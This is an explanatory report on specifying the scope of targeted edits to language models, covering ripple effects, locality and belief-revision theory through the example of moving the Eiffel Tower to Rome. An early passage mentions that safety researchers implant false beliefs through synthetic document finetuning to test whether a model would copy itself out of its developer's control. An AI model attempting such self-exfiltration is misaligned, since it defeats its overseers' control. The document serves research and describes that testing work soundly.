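# Specifying which beliefs should change after a targeted edit to an AI model

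## What a targeted edit is and why its scope has to be specified

A targeted edit is a deliberate change to one fact or one behaviour of a trained AI model, made without retraining the model from scratch. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from a very large body of writing and pick up many facts in the process. Some of those facts go out of date, and some were wrong to begin with. Training a new model for every correction would cost far too much, so researchers have looked for ways to change one fact and leave the rest alone. This field is called model editing or knowledge editing. Leaving the rest alone is difficult because facts are connected, and a change to one is usually a reason to change some others. An edit's scope is the set of other beliefs or behaviours that should change because of it.

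The simplest reason to edit a model is that a fact has changed, as when a footballer changes clubs or a singer releases a new album. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) also mentions correcting individual mistakes and removing sensitive information. Safety researchers can also use editing to insert a deliberately false fact. For example, to find out whether a model would try to copy itself out of its developer's control if it had the chance, they can try to make it believe that the chance exists and watch what it does. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses this kind of experiment.

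### How developers write an edit and carry it out

An edit is usually written as a change to a triple. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, represent a fact as (s, r, o), where s is a subject, r a relation and o an object. An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation, so (s, r, o) becomes (s, r, o′). Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish this kind of edit, a modification, from an injection, which adds a fact that the model lacked. The difference matters for relations that allow several objects, such as sibling, because a new sibling doesn't replace the existing ones the way a new birthplace replaces the old one.

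An edit does less to the model than the notation suggests. Hase and colleagues point out that, in practice, an editing method changes the model's output for some prompt, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", from an unwanted completion to a wanted one. Whether anything else changes as a result has to be tested.

Weight editing changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, treats one layer of the network as a memory that links a subject to facts about it, and makes a small change to that layer so that it links the subject to the new object. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a more recent method of the same kind.

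In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The change lasts only as long as the statement stays in the prompt. This simple method scored better than weight editing on Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model further on many generated documents written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model used this description to write documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

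Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, also describe methods that train a second network to compute the weight change, add extra parameters to the model, or keep new facts in an external store for the model to consult. In their experiments, the methods that alter parameters consistently damaged the model's core abilities, and a simple lookup of stored facts did better under every condition they tried. But a better method still doesn't determine the scope of an edit. The triple specifies only a subject, a relation and an object, not the consequences of the edit. A universe context can include consequences, but someone has to decide what they are.

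### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Several groups have used the same example, and it is a good one because everybody knows the facts. The edit is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", or, as Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, write it, (Eiffel Tower, located in city, Paris → Rome). Once a developer has made it, a user might ask the model any of these questions:

- Which country is the tower in?
- How tall is it?
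- Who built it?
- Where did the 1889 World's Fair take place, for which the tower served as the entrance arch?
- Is Rome in Italy?
- What stands on the Champ de Mars, the Paris park that is the tower's actual site?
- Where in Rome does the tower stand, and what became of the building that used to occupy the spot?
- In which city is the Louvre?

Some of these questions look easy. The edit shouldn't change the tower's height or anything about the Louvre. The World's Fair is harder because the answer depends on how the tower came to be in Rome. If engineers took it apart last year and rebuilt it there, the fair still took place in Paris. If the tower has always stood in Rome, either the fair took place there too or it had some other entrance. The question about the tower's exact site comes from a reader's comment under *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the limits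 of ROME. The commenter argued that even someone with perfect editing tools would face this question, because the task is underspecified and "it is not clear by default how deep the rabbit hole goes."

The edit alone does not answer even the first question on the list. The statements "the tower is in Rome", "Rome is in Italy" and "the tower is in France" cannot all be true, because anything in a city is also in the country that contains the city, and France and Italy do not overlap. The edit requires keeping the first statement, so one of the other two must be rejected, but logic alone does not determine which.

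Nearly everyone would give up "the tower is in France", because putting the tower in Italy changes fewer other facts than putting Rome in France. Cohen and colleagues use moving Rome to France as their example of an edit with many consequences, including for the country of the Colosseum and the language that people speak in Rome. That is a sensible reason, but it depends on a preference for small changes and a view about which facts are firm, and the triple contains neither. A novelist whose plot has France annexing Rome could ask for exactly the same edit and want the model to conclude that Rome is in France.

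### Ripple effects, locality and open questions

The ripple effects of an edit are the further changes it requires in related facts. For example, if an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and Rome stays in Italy, the tower's country has to change from France to Italy. Cohen and colleagues formally define the ripple effect as the set of triples that the model needs to add, modify or delete "to reflect the world state after the edit". This definition assumes that there is only one such state. That is more or less true when a footballer has actually changed clubs, because the related facts can be looked up, but the tower never moved, so somebody has to choose which state the edit should produce.

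Locality, also called specificity, is the requirement that beliefs outside the scope stay the same. For example, the tower's height and the city of the Louvre should not change. Ren and colleagues measure locality as the share of unrelated queries on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. This measure is clear enough once someone has listed the unrelated queries, but the list depends on what counts as unrelated. The Louvre is unrelated to the tower's new address in one sense, but closely related in another because it and the tower are famous sights in the same city.

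An open question is one whose answer the edit, as stated, does not settle. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one open question is where in Rome it stands. A more instructive one is what happens to the Champ de Mars, the tower's park in Paris. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) used this example to test longer texts. Edited models wrote one article about the subject of an edit and a second about something closely related, such as the tower and then the park. For an edit to succeed, the first article had to treat it as true, the second could not contradict it, the articles had to be consistent internally and with each other, and other known facts had to change as little as possible. The articles could be consistent whether the park stayed in Paris without the tower or moved to Rome with it. The requirement of minimal change favours the first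 outcome, because losing a landmark changes the park less than moving to another city and country. But Rosati and colleagues added that requirement to the edit, and a different rule could have favoured moving the park to Rome.

Papers use "ripple effect" in different senses, which can mislead readers. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses the term for unintended changes to other facts, nearly the reverse of the sense above. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes positive ripple effects, which should follow from the edit, from negative ones, which disturb facts that should have stayed the same. In this report's terms, a negative ripple effect is a failure of locality.

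An edit can thus fail by spreading too little or too far, and the post *But is it really in Rome* gives examples of both. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome in GPT-2, a small early language model, the model gave directions to the tower that led past the Colosseum. But when prompted for the name of the famous tower in Paris, it still produced the Eiffel Tower. The edit worked when the subject's name appeared in the prompt and mostly failed otherwise. A hackathon project cited in the post showed the opposite failure. After an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model was given a prompt that mentioned the Louvre and then began a sentence about where Barack Obama is from, and it completed the sentence with "Rome".

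Reducing one kind of failure may increase the other. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares two models after SDF. The 3-billion-parameter model carried the false fact over to related beliefs, as expected, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model preserved the control beliefs more reliably but did not always carry the false fact over strongly. Which model did better depends on how much each kind of error matters, and whoever specifies the edit has to decide that.

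Without a specification, it is hard to say whether some effects are failures. Friedman and Song made the Eiffel Tower edit in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and compared which internal features (patterns of activity that tend to go with a topic) were active before and after. Features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy appeared, while features for the French Revolution and French port cities disappeared. It is impossible to tell from the list of features alone whether these changes are just what it takes to associate a building with Rome, or whether the model will now mention Caesar when someone asks about wrought iron.

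### Whether there are beliefs to edit

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs and that they should be consistent with one another. Hase and colleagues question this assumption by asking what kind of thing a language model is. The answer affects who must ensure that an edit's consequences are right.

If a model is like an agent with a single set of beliefs that aims at truth, an editor could reasonably leave it to work out many of the consequences of an edit, as one would expect a colleague to do after hearing a piece of news. If such a model then put the tower in both Rome and France, the mistake would be its own. The evidence for this view of models is that developers train chatbots on human ratings, which reward truthful and consistent answers.

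On a rival view, a model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, and beliefs belong only to whichever writer it is imitating at the moment. An edit with no stated scope then leaves it unclear whose belief should change. A model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when it writes as an encyclopaedia and in Paris when it writes as a Parisian novelist of the 1920s isn't necessarily wrong. Whoever writes the edit would have to state which voices it covers.

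On a third view, the model is a database. A database does not aim to be consistent, so any contradictions in it are the developers' fault, and they would have to enter every consequence of an edit themselves.

Hase and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows how far training for truthfulness has turned models from stores of text into agents that aim at truth. This makes a failed edit hard to diagnose. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training data without aiming for consistency at all. Even if models are agents, they learn from a fixed body of text and a fixed set of human ratings, so nothing in their training requires them to practise revising beliefs. If they do have that ability, a few steps of further training towards the word "Rome" may not engage it. Hase and colleagues do acknowledge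 some evidence to the contrary, which is that during finetuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved more informative.

Capable models have since come to look more like believers, at least from the outside. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that early models are not usefully seen as having beliefs, while highly capable ones behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the same purely predictive standard, under which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. It also warns that a change of context easily shifts what a model seems to believe, and that models readily start playing a role when a situation is described to them.

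Some evidence supports the warning. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which takes the view that models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs, describes an attempt to make a model believe a falsehood about honey going bad. SDF worked moderately well, but simply telling the model to pretend that the falsehood was true scored 100% on all four measures of belief. Slocum and colleagues separated the two methods more clearly by having a second model argue against the false fact. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it, while SDF-trained models mostly kept it, except where it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

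From here on, "belief" is a working term for what a model asserts, assigns high probability to and relies on across many questions and tasks. By this definition, a model that pretended consistently enough would count as believing. That is acceptable when specifying how a model should answer and act, but it is a real weakness in a safety test, where the researcher may need to know whether the model believes something or is only pretending to. The definition also leaves open whether the model is best seen as an agent, a simulator or a database. Until that is settled, it is safer to write down the wanted consequences of an edit than to rely on the model to infer them. The definition is still demanding. GPT-2 did not meet it after the ROME edit, since it directed visitors to the Eiffel Tower past the Colosseum but still named the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris.

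## Deciding whether the edit records a change, corrects an error or supposes something false

The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can stand for three instructions. It can record a change, if engineers moved the tower last year. It can correct an error, if the tower has always stood in Rome and the model was wrong about Paris. Or it can introduce a supposition, for a story or an argument, that the model should reason from without believing it. Asking where the tower stood in 1950 distinguishes a change from a correction. The answer is Paris if the tower has since moved, and Rome if the model was wrong all along. The sentence can't express a fourth kind of edit, deletion, in which the developer wants the model to stop believing that the tower is in Paris without placing it in another city.

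Hase and colleagues describe model editing as essentially belief revision, which logicians have studied since the 1980s. Strictly speaking, however, revision covers only the correction of errors. Edits that record a change, make a supposition or delete a belief follow other rules.

### Correcting an error

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which is a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what an agent is committed to believing. That reading suits a specification, which sets a standard for the edited model to meet.

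AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and removes nothing. Formally, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent.

Expansion alone can't put the tower in Rome. The model already believes that the tower is in Paris, and every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the model would be committed to believing everything. The Levi identity avoids this by defining revision in two steps:

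K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The model first stops believing that p is false and then adds p. In this case, it has to stop believing that the tower is not in Rome, which requires giving up either "the tower is in Paris" or the belief that a building can't be in two cities at once. It can then add "the tower is in Rome" without contradiction.

Eight postulates govern revision. The last two deal with statements that combine two others.

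| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires of the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | It accepts whatever follows from its beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | It believes the edited statement. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It believes nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs together with p. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If it did not believe that p was false, it gives nothing up. |
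| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | It does not contradict itself, unless p does. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Rewording the edit makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | An edit by "p and q" yields nothing beyond an edit by p with q then added. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If the edit by p does not rule q out, an edit by "p and q" yields at least as much. |

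The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that satisfies these postulates but discards everything except p and its consequences whenever p contradicts an old belief. A model that knew only that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and what follows from that, would therefore satisfy them. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) explains that the postulates allow a range of results. Choosing among these results requires something outside logic.

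Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The agent gives up the least entrenched first. A law of nature is normally more entrenched than a single fact because it explains more. The usual preference for giving up "the tower is in France" fits this ordering, because "Rome is in Italy" is more entrenched.

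Whoever supplies the entrenchment ordering in effect decides the scope of the edit, because the ordering determines which beliefs are kept. When an agent contracts by p, it keeps a belief q if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In the tower edit, p is "the tower is not in Rome", so "p or q" means "if the tower is in Rome, then q". The model therefore keeps "Rome is in Italy" if it holds "if the tower is in Rome, then Rome is in Italy" more firmly than "the tower is not in Rome".

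Almeida and Casals (2026) find in their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, that the theory offers little guidance on obtaining such an ordering from users, data or experts. A developer cannot infer it from a model's answers to factual questions either. Camargo (2026) observes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that two people with the same beliefs may revise them differently because they hold some more firmly than others.

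### Recording a change

AGM deals with new information about a world that stays the same. Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) argues that no single set of postulates suits every application, and that bringing a database up to date after the world changes requires a separate operation, called update.

Their best-known example concerns a book and a magazine. Exactly one of them is on the floor, and the agent doesn't know which. If someone tells the agent that the book is on the floor, the agent should conclude that the magazine is not. But if someone puts the book on the floor, the agent should draw no conclusion about the magazine. The magazine may have been there already, in which case both are there now.

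Revision and update differ in how they treat possible worlds, meaning the complete situations that the agent's beliefs allow. The agent starts with two, one with only the book on the floor and one with only the magazine. In revision, the agent discards the magazine world because it conflicts with the new information. In update, the agent works out what each world would be like after the change. The book world stays as it is, and the magazine world becomes one with both on the floor. Both outcomes are possible, so the agent doesn't know where the magazine is.

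Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, give the general formula for update, and Aravanis gives the one for revision:

- Revision: [K ∗ p] = min([p], ≤K)
- Update: [K ◇ p] = the union, over every world w in [K], of min([p], ≤w)

Here [K] is the set of worlds that the beliefs allow, [p] is the set in which p is true, and min selects the most plausible worlds in a set. Revision uses one plausibility ranking, ≤K, for the whole belief set. Update uses a separate ranking, ≤w, for each world that might be the real one, and collects the results.

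The same ambiguity can arise in an ordinary edit. Suppose a model knows that exactly one of two executives sits on a company's board, and an edit adds "Smith sits on the board." If the edit identifies which executive was already on the board, then the other is not on it. If the edit records that the company has just appointed Smith, the other may be on the board too.

An edit that records a change also has to preserve what was true before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Katsuno and Mendelzon's way of doing this, which attaches a time to each belief. *History Matters* (2023) applies a similar idea to language models by extending the usual (subject, relation, object) triple to (s, r, o, t_s, t_u), where the fact holds from t_s to t_u. After an edit, the model should give the new object when asked about the present and the old one when asked about an earlier date or about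 the "previous" holder.

Standard weight-editing methods don't make this distinction. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that they treat every edit as a replacement. For instance, after an edit that makes Donald Trump the current US president, the model should still answer "Biden" when asked who was president in 2023, but it often answers "Trump". The paper traces the problem to the place where these methods write the new fact. In Llama 3, the internal representation of the subject there is almost the same whichever date the prompt mentions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97), and the date affects the answer only in later layers. A single edit there therefore can't store a separate answer for each date.

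PRISM Edit writes one representation from which the model's later layers can produce either the old or the new answer, depending on the date. On Llama 3, it scored 23.3 points higher than the best earlier method on a measure of temporal consistency and 33.7 points higher on questions that mention no date. The accompanying benchmark, which has 22,708 records, requires the old answer for dates before a change and the new answer for dates after it or when the question gives no date. A correction would need a different specification, because the old answer was never right.

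### Supposing something false

A supposition may look like a revision that the agent can later take back, but it can have different consequences. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the first, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. The second is much more doubtful, because it is true only if another assassin was ready to act. Someone who believes that Oswald acted alone should reject it.

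An agent reaches the first sentence by revising its beliefs. It keeps the well-established fact of the assassination and concludes that it was wrong about the culprit. The second sentence is a counterfactual supposition. The agent imagines that Oswald acted differently and works out what would have followed, so it no longer holds the assassination fixed. Philosophers usually analyse such sentences in terms of closest worlds, the situations where the supposition is true and as little else as possible differs from the actual one.

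The tower example gives a similar pair of sentences. If the edit corrects an error, it is reasonable to say "If the tower is in Rome, millions of visitors to Paris have been mistaken about what they saw", because those visitors' reports are part of the evidence. But it is absurd to say "If Eiffel had built the tower in Rome, millions of visitors to Paris would have been mistaken about what they saw", because they would have seen no tower there.

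A supposition also leaves the model's actual beliefs unchanged. A model helping with a novel set in an altered Rome should put the tower there in the story but still direct a real tourist to Paris. In contrast, a safety researcher who implants a fact they know is false needs the model to accept it as true, so the model should treat the edit as a change or a correction. When the researcher writes a universe context for synthetic document finetuning, counterfactual reasoning can help them decide what the imagined world is like, but the model should treat the resulting documents as reports about the real world.

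Many benchmarks leave unstated whether an edit records a change, corrects an error or supposes something false. Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations of model editing measure how well a method turns a true output into a false one, such as the claim that Seattle's Space Needle is in London. They also cite evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method will correct real errors.

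### Withdrawing a belief

Contraction is the natural way to formalize deletion. Its result must be a subset of K and must not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. A model that stops believing the tower is in Paris therefore can't keep believing both that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris.

Withdrawing a belief, called contraction, is different from denying it. After a contraction, the model has no view on whether the tower is in Paris. An edit to "the tower is not in Paris" instead gives the model a new belief and raises the question of where the tower is. Hase and colleagues give the example of a British prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. The prime minister might live in any of several other places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

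Recovery is the most disputed AGM postulate. It requires K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which means an agent who gives up p and then accepts it again gets back all its original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where it fails. Someone believes George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. They then stop believing he is a criminal, so they must also stop believing he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that he is a shoplifter. This implies that he is a criminal, so by Recovery they must again believe he is a mass murderer.

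This would be a serious defect in a deletion made for privacy. Suppose a developer removes the belief that a woman lives in Lyon, and this also removes her street address. If the deletion satisfied Recovery, a user could restore the address just by telling the model that she lives in Lyon. Anyone who specifies a deletion should therefore state what must not come back when the model learns something related.

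Another criticism of AGM is that a belief set doesn't record why the agent holds each belief. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to, although their belief sets were the same.

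One remedy is a belief base, a smaller set that contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently. A derived belief then disappears when it loses its support. Contraction on belief bases doesn't always satisfy recovery. Almeida and Casals describe an older approach from computer science, the truth maintenance systems that Jon Doyle developed in the 1970s, which record the reasons for each belief.

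The same issue matters for language models, because a conclusion may have more than one reason behind it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a conclusion survives the loss of one of its reasons. The researchers gave each model some evidence and a question, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked again. In their simplest task, three candidates had scores and one also had priority. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if there was none, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the priority. The answer should have stayed the same in half of the cases, where that candidate also had the highest score, and changed in the rest.

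They tested ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and on three sets of reasoning problems adapted from earlier benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, first when the models answered directly and then when they wrote a brief reason before answering.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should change: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: with reasoning |
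|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI (keeping track of a changing situation) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO (logical inference) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (logical inference) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On every task except bAbI, the models did much worse when the answer should have stayed the same than when it should have changed. They often dropped a conclusion along with one of its reasons, even when another reason was enough to support it. A model could do well on the answers that should have changed just by changing its answer whenever it saw a withdrawal, so the high score on those cases is not good evidence of careful reasoning. The largest models weren't always the best. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17.1% of cases, compared with 91.1% for the smaller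 Llama-3.1-8B.

Telling the models to check the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points on answers that should have stayed the same. Further training on the same kind of task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But when Park and colleagues trained models only on the candidate task, accuracy on the other three tasks rose by 2.0 to 6.0 points. So the training may have taught the models the pattern of each task more than a general ability to reconsider evidence.

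The evidence in this study was in the prompt, so the results don't show what happens after a deletion from a model's weights. The strongest current models may also do better. The results are still a reason to list the conclusions that a deletion should leave in place and to test whether they remain.

### The Eiffel Tower under the four readings

The table applies the four kinds of edit to some of the earlier questions about the tower, together with the question about 1950.

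| Question | Moved last year | Always there | Imagined there | Belief in Paris withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the tower stand in 1950? | Paris | Rome | Rome in the story, Paris in fact | No view |
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy | Italy in the story, France in fact | France, if the model has independent grounds for that; otherwise no view |
| Where did the 1889 World's Fair take place? | Paris, with the tower as its entrance arch | Open: Paris with another entrance, or Rome | In the story, it depends on where the imagined history departs from the real one | Paris, if the model gives up another belief that places the tower there |
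| What stands on the Champ de Mars? | Open, but not the tower | Open, but not the tower | In the story, open but not the tower; in fact, the tower | No view on whether the tower does |
| Where in Rome does the tower stand? | Open | Open | Open in the story | Does not arise |
| How tall is it? Is Rome in Italy? In which city is the Louvre? | As before | As before | As before | As before |

The questions in the last row have the same answers under every reading, so a test of only these questions could not show whether a method had made the intended kind of edit. The question about 1950 distinguishes a move from a correction, and a question about the real world distinguishes both from a supposition.

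Knowing the kind of edit narrows the possible consequences but doesn't always settle them, so some answers in the table also depend on further choices. For example, if the tower has always been in Rome, where the model should place the World's Fair depends on whether it holds "the fair was in Paris" more firmly than "the tower was its entrance arch".

### Why one rule cannot cover every edit

It would be convenient to have one rule that covered corrections and suppositions alike. The Ramsey test, which comes from a suggestion by the philosopher F. P. Ramsey, seems to provide one. According to the test, an agent should accept "if p, then q" exactly when it would believe q after revising its beliefs by p. In symbols:

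(p ⇒ q) ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K ∗ p

If the Ramsey test held for language models, a developer could learn the consequences of an edit in advance by asking the model what would be true if the edited statement were true. But Gärdenfors proved in the 1980s that the test conflicts with plausible postulates for belief revision when "if" sentences count as ordinary beliefs.

Three imaginary models show why. Model A believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and has no view on the Louvre. Model B believes that the Louvre is in Paris and has no view on the tower. Model C believes that both are in Paris. Each model then learns that at least one of the buildings is not in Paris.

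This contradicts nothing A believes, so by Vacuity A still believes that the tower is in Paris. By the Ramsey test, A must have believed from the start that if at least one of the buildings is not in Paris, the tower is. In the same way, B must have believed that if at least one is not in Paris, the Louvre is. C shares both beliefs. By the Ramsey test again, C must now believe that the tower is in Paris, that the Louvre is in Paris and that at least one of them is not. These three beliefs contradict each other, although the new information was consistent.

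The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Hans Rott rejected the Ramsey test as a criterion for "if" sentences. Levi kept the test but denied that "if" sentences belong in the belief set. Neither reply is generally accepted.

Update avoids the contradiction in another way. Suppose the news is that at least one of the buildings has left Paris. Model A allows for the possibility that both were there, in which case the one that left may have been the tower. Updating A therefore doesn't produce the belief that the tower is still in Paris, which the argument for the contradiction needs. But update is unsuitable for corrections because it doesn't satisfy Vacuity, the postulate that lets someone who learns that the book is on the floor conclude that the magazine isn't.

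So a developer can't specify every edit with one rule, and has to state which kind each edit is. The developer also has to treat beliefs in "if" sentences separately when deciding which beliefs to preserve, because even deleting a belief can add one of these. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, you stop believing that the man in the next hotel room is deaf, and so gain a reason to believe that you would keep him awake if you practised the trumpet at night.

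### Refusing an edit and making several

Critics also object that AGM accepts every new statement, as its Success postulate requires. A developer who makes a deliberate edit usually wants this, but may not want the model to accept every claim that a user types into a prompt. Some later theories let the agent reject new statements. In David Makinson's screened revision, for example, the agent rejects any statement that conflicts with a set of core beliefs, which are immune to change.

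A model could also accept only part of an edit. Aravanis and Koutras discuss a robot told to put a cup on a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, standard update can produce an impossible result, in which the broken cup is full. Their version accepts only the part that can happen, so the broken cup ends up on the table, empty. An edit that combines several changes can raise the same problem, so its specification should state whether the model may accept some changes without the others.

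The AGM postulates also barely constrain a series of edits. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed additional postulates for this in 1997. One of them requires that if q contradicts p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Suppose a developer edits the model to believe that the tower is in Rome, then edits it again to believe that the tower is in Paris. The model originally believed that the tower was in Paris, so the postulate requires its final beliefs to be exactly the original ones. That makes sense if the first edit was a mistake, but not if engineers had moved the tower twice, because the model should then believe that the tower was once in Rome.

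*Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) lists several methods for handling repeated revision and notes that none is universally accepted. Lexicographic revision applies a new belief in all possible situations, while natural revision does so only in the most believed of the situations where it is true.

Lexicographic and natural revision give different results after two edits about the tower. The first edit is "the tower is in Rome", from which the model infers that the tower is in Italy. The second is "the tower is not in Italy". Under lexicographic revision, the model keeps the belief that the tower is in Rome and infers that Rome is not in Italy. Natural revision instead restores its earlier belief that the tower is in Paris. Anyone who plans a series of edits therefore has to state whether a later edit may undo an earlier one.

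## Choosing which facts to hold fixed

After deciding what kind of edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is, a developer still has to work out which other beliefs should change with it. The usual rule is to change as little as possible. Under this rule, a belief should change if it is false in all the closest possible worlds where the edit is true, and stay if it is true in all of them.

The rule fits suppositions and recorded changes most directly. For a correction, "closest" has to mean most plausible given what the model already believes. In every case the result depends on what makes one world closer than another, which philosophers have debated for decades.

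### Goodman's problem

Nelson Goodman raised the difficulty in 1947 with the example of a match that nobody strikes. It seems true that if someone had struck the match, it would have lit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that for a struck match to light, there must also be oxygen in the room, the match must be dry, there can't be much wind, and so on without any obvious end. Anyone who accepts that the match would have lit relies on all of these background facts.

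Someone judging whether a match would have lit if struck can't hold every actual fact fixed, because one actual fact is that the match did not light. That fact is logically consistent with the match being struck, since a match can be struck without lighting. Goodman said we may keep only the facts that are "cotenable" with the supposition. The obvious definition of these, the facts that would still hold if someone had struck the match, is circular because it uses another counterfactual.

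The Eiffel Tower edit has the same problem. A model edited to believe that the tower is in Rome can consistently keep either "Rome is in Italy" or "the tower is in France", but not both.

The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed one response, called premise semantics, which sorts the background facts into a non-negotiable set and a negotiable set. To evaluate a supposition, one adds all the non-negotiable facts to it, then as many negotiable ones as consistency allows. If there is more than one way to do this, a consequence counts only if it follows in all of them. In the tower example, the supposition is that the tower is in Rome. Suppose the non-negotiable facts are that a building is in the same country as its city and that France and Italy don't overlap. If "Rome is in Italy" and "the tower is in France" are both negotiable, one can keep either but not both, so the tower's country remains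 open. If "Rome is in Italy" is non-negotiable, the tower must be in Italy. "Rome is in Italy" is then an anchor, an existing belief that the editor holds fixed while working out the consequences.

In Kratzer's theory, context determines which facts to hold fixed. W. V. Quine's example was Julius Caesar in command in the Korean War. It sounds right that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, but that he would have used catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. An edit written as a triple comes without a conversation to determine which facts to hold fixed.

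### One closest world or several

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) gave the best-known definitions of when a counterfactual is true. Here, p > q means "if p were true, q would be true", and w is the actual world.

- **Stalnaker:** p > q is true at w if and only if q is true at f(p, w), where f selects the single world closest to w in which p is true.
- **Lewis:** p > q is true at w if and only if either p is true in no accessible world, or some world where p and q are both true is closer to w than every world where p is true and q is false.

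An accessible world is one that is possible in the relevant sense. If there is always at least one closest world, Lewis's definition reduces to min([p], ≤w) ⊆ [q], meaning that q is true in all the closest worlds where p is true. The formula for update uses the same set of closest worlds.

The two definitions differ when worlds tie for closest. Suppose the tower stands beside the Tiber in one world and in the park of the Villa Borghese in another, and these two worlds are equally close, with none closer. Lewis would call it false that the tower would stand by the Tiber, and also false that it would stand somewhere else. Stalnaker would say one of these claims must be true, because his definition allows only one closest world. He accepted every sentence of the form (p > q) or (p > not-q), a principle called conditional excluded middle.

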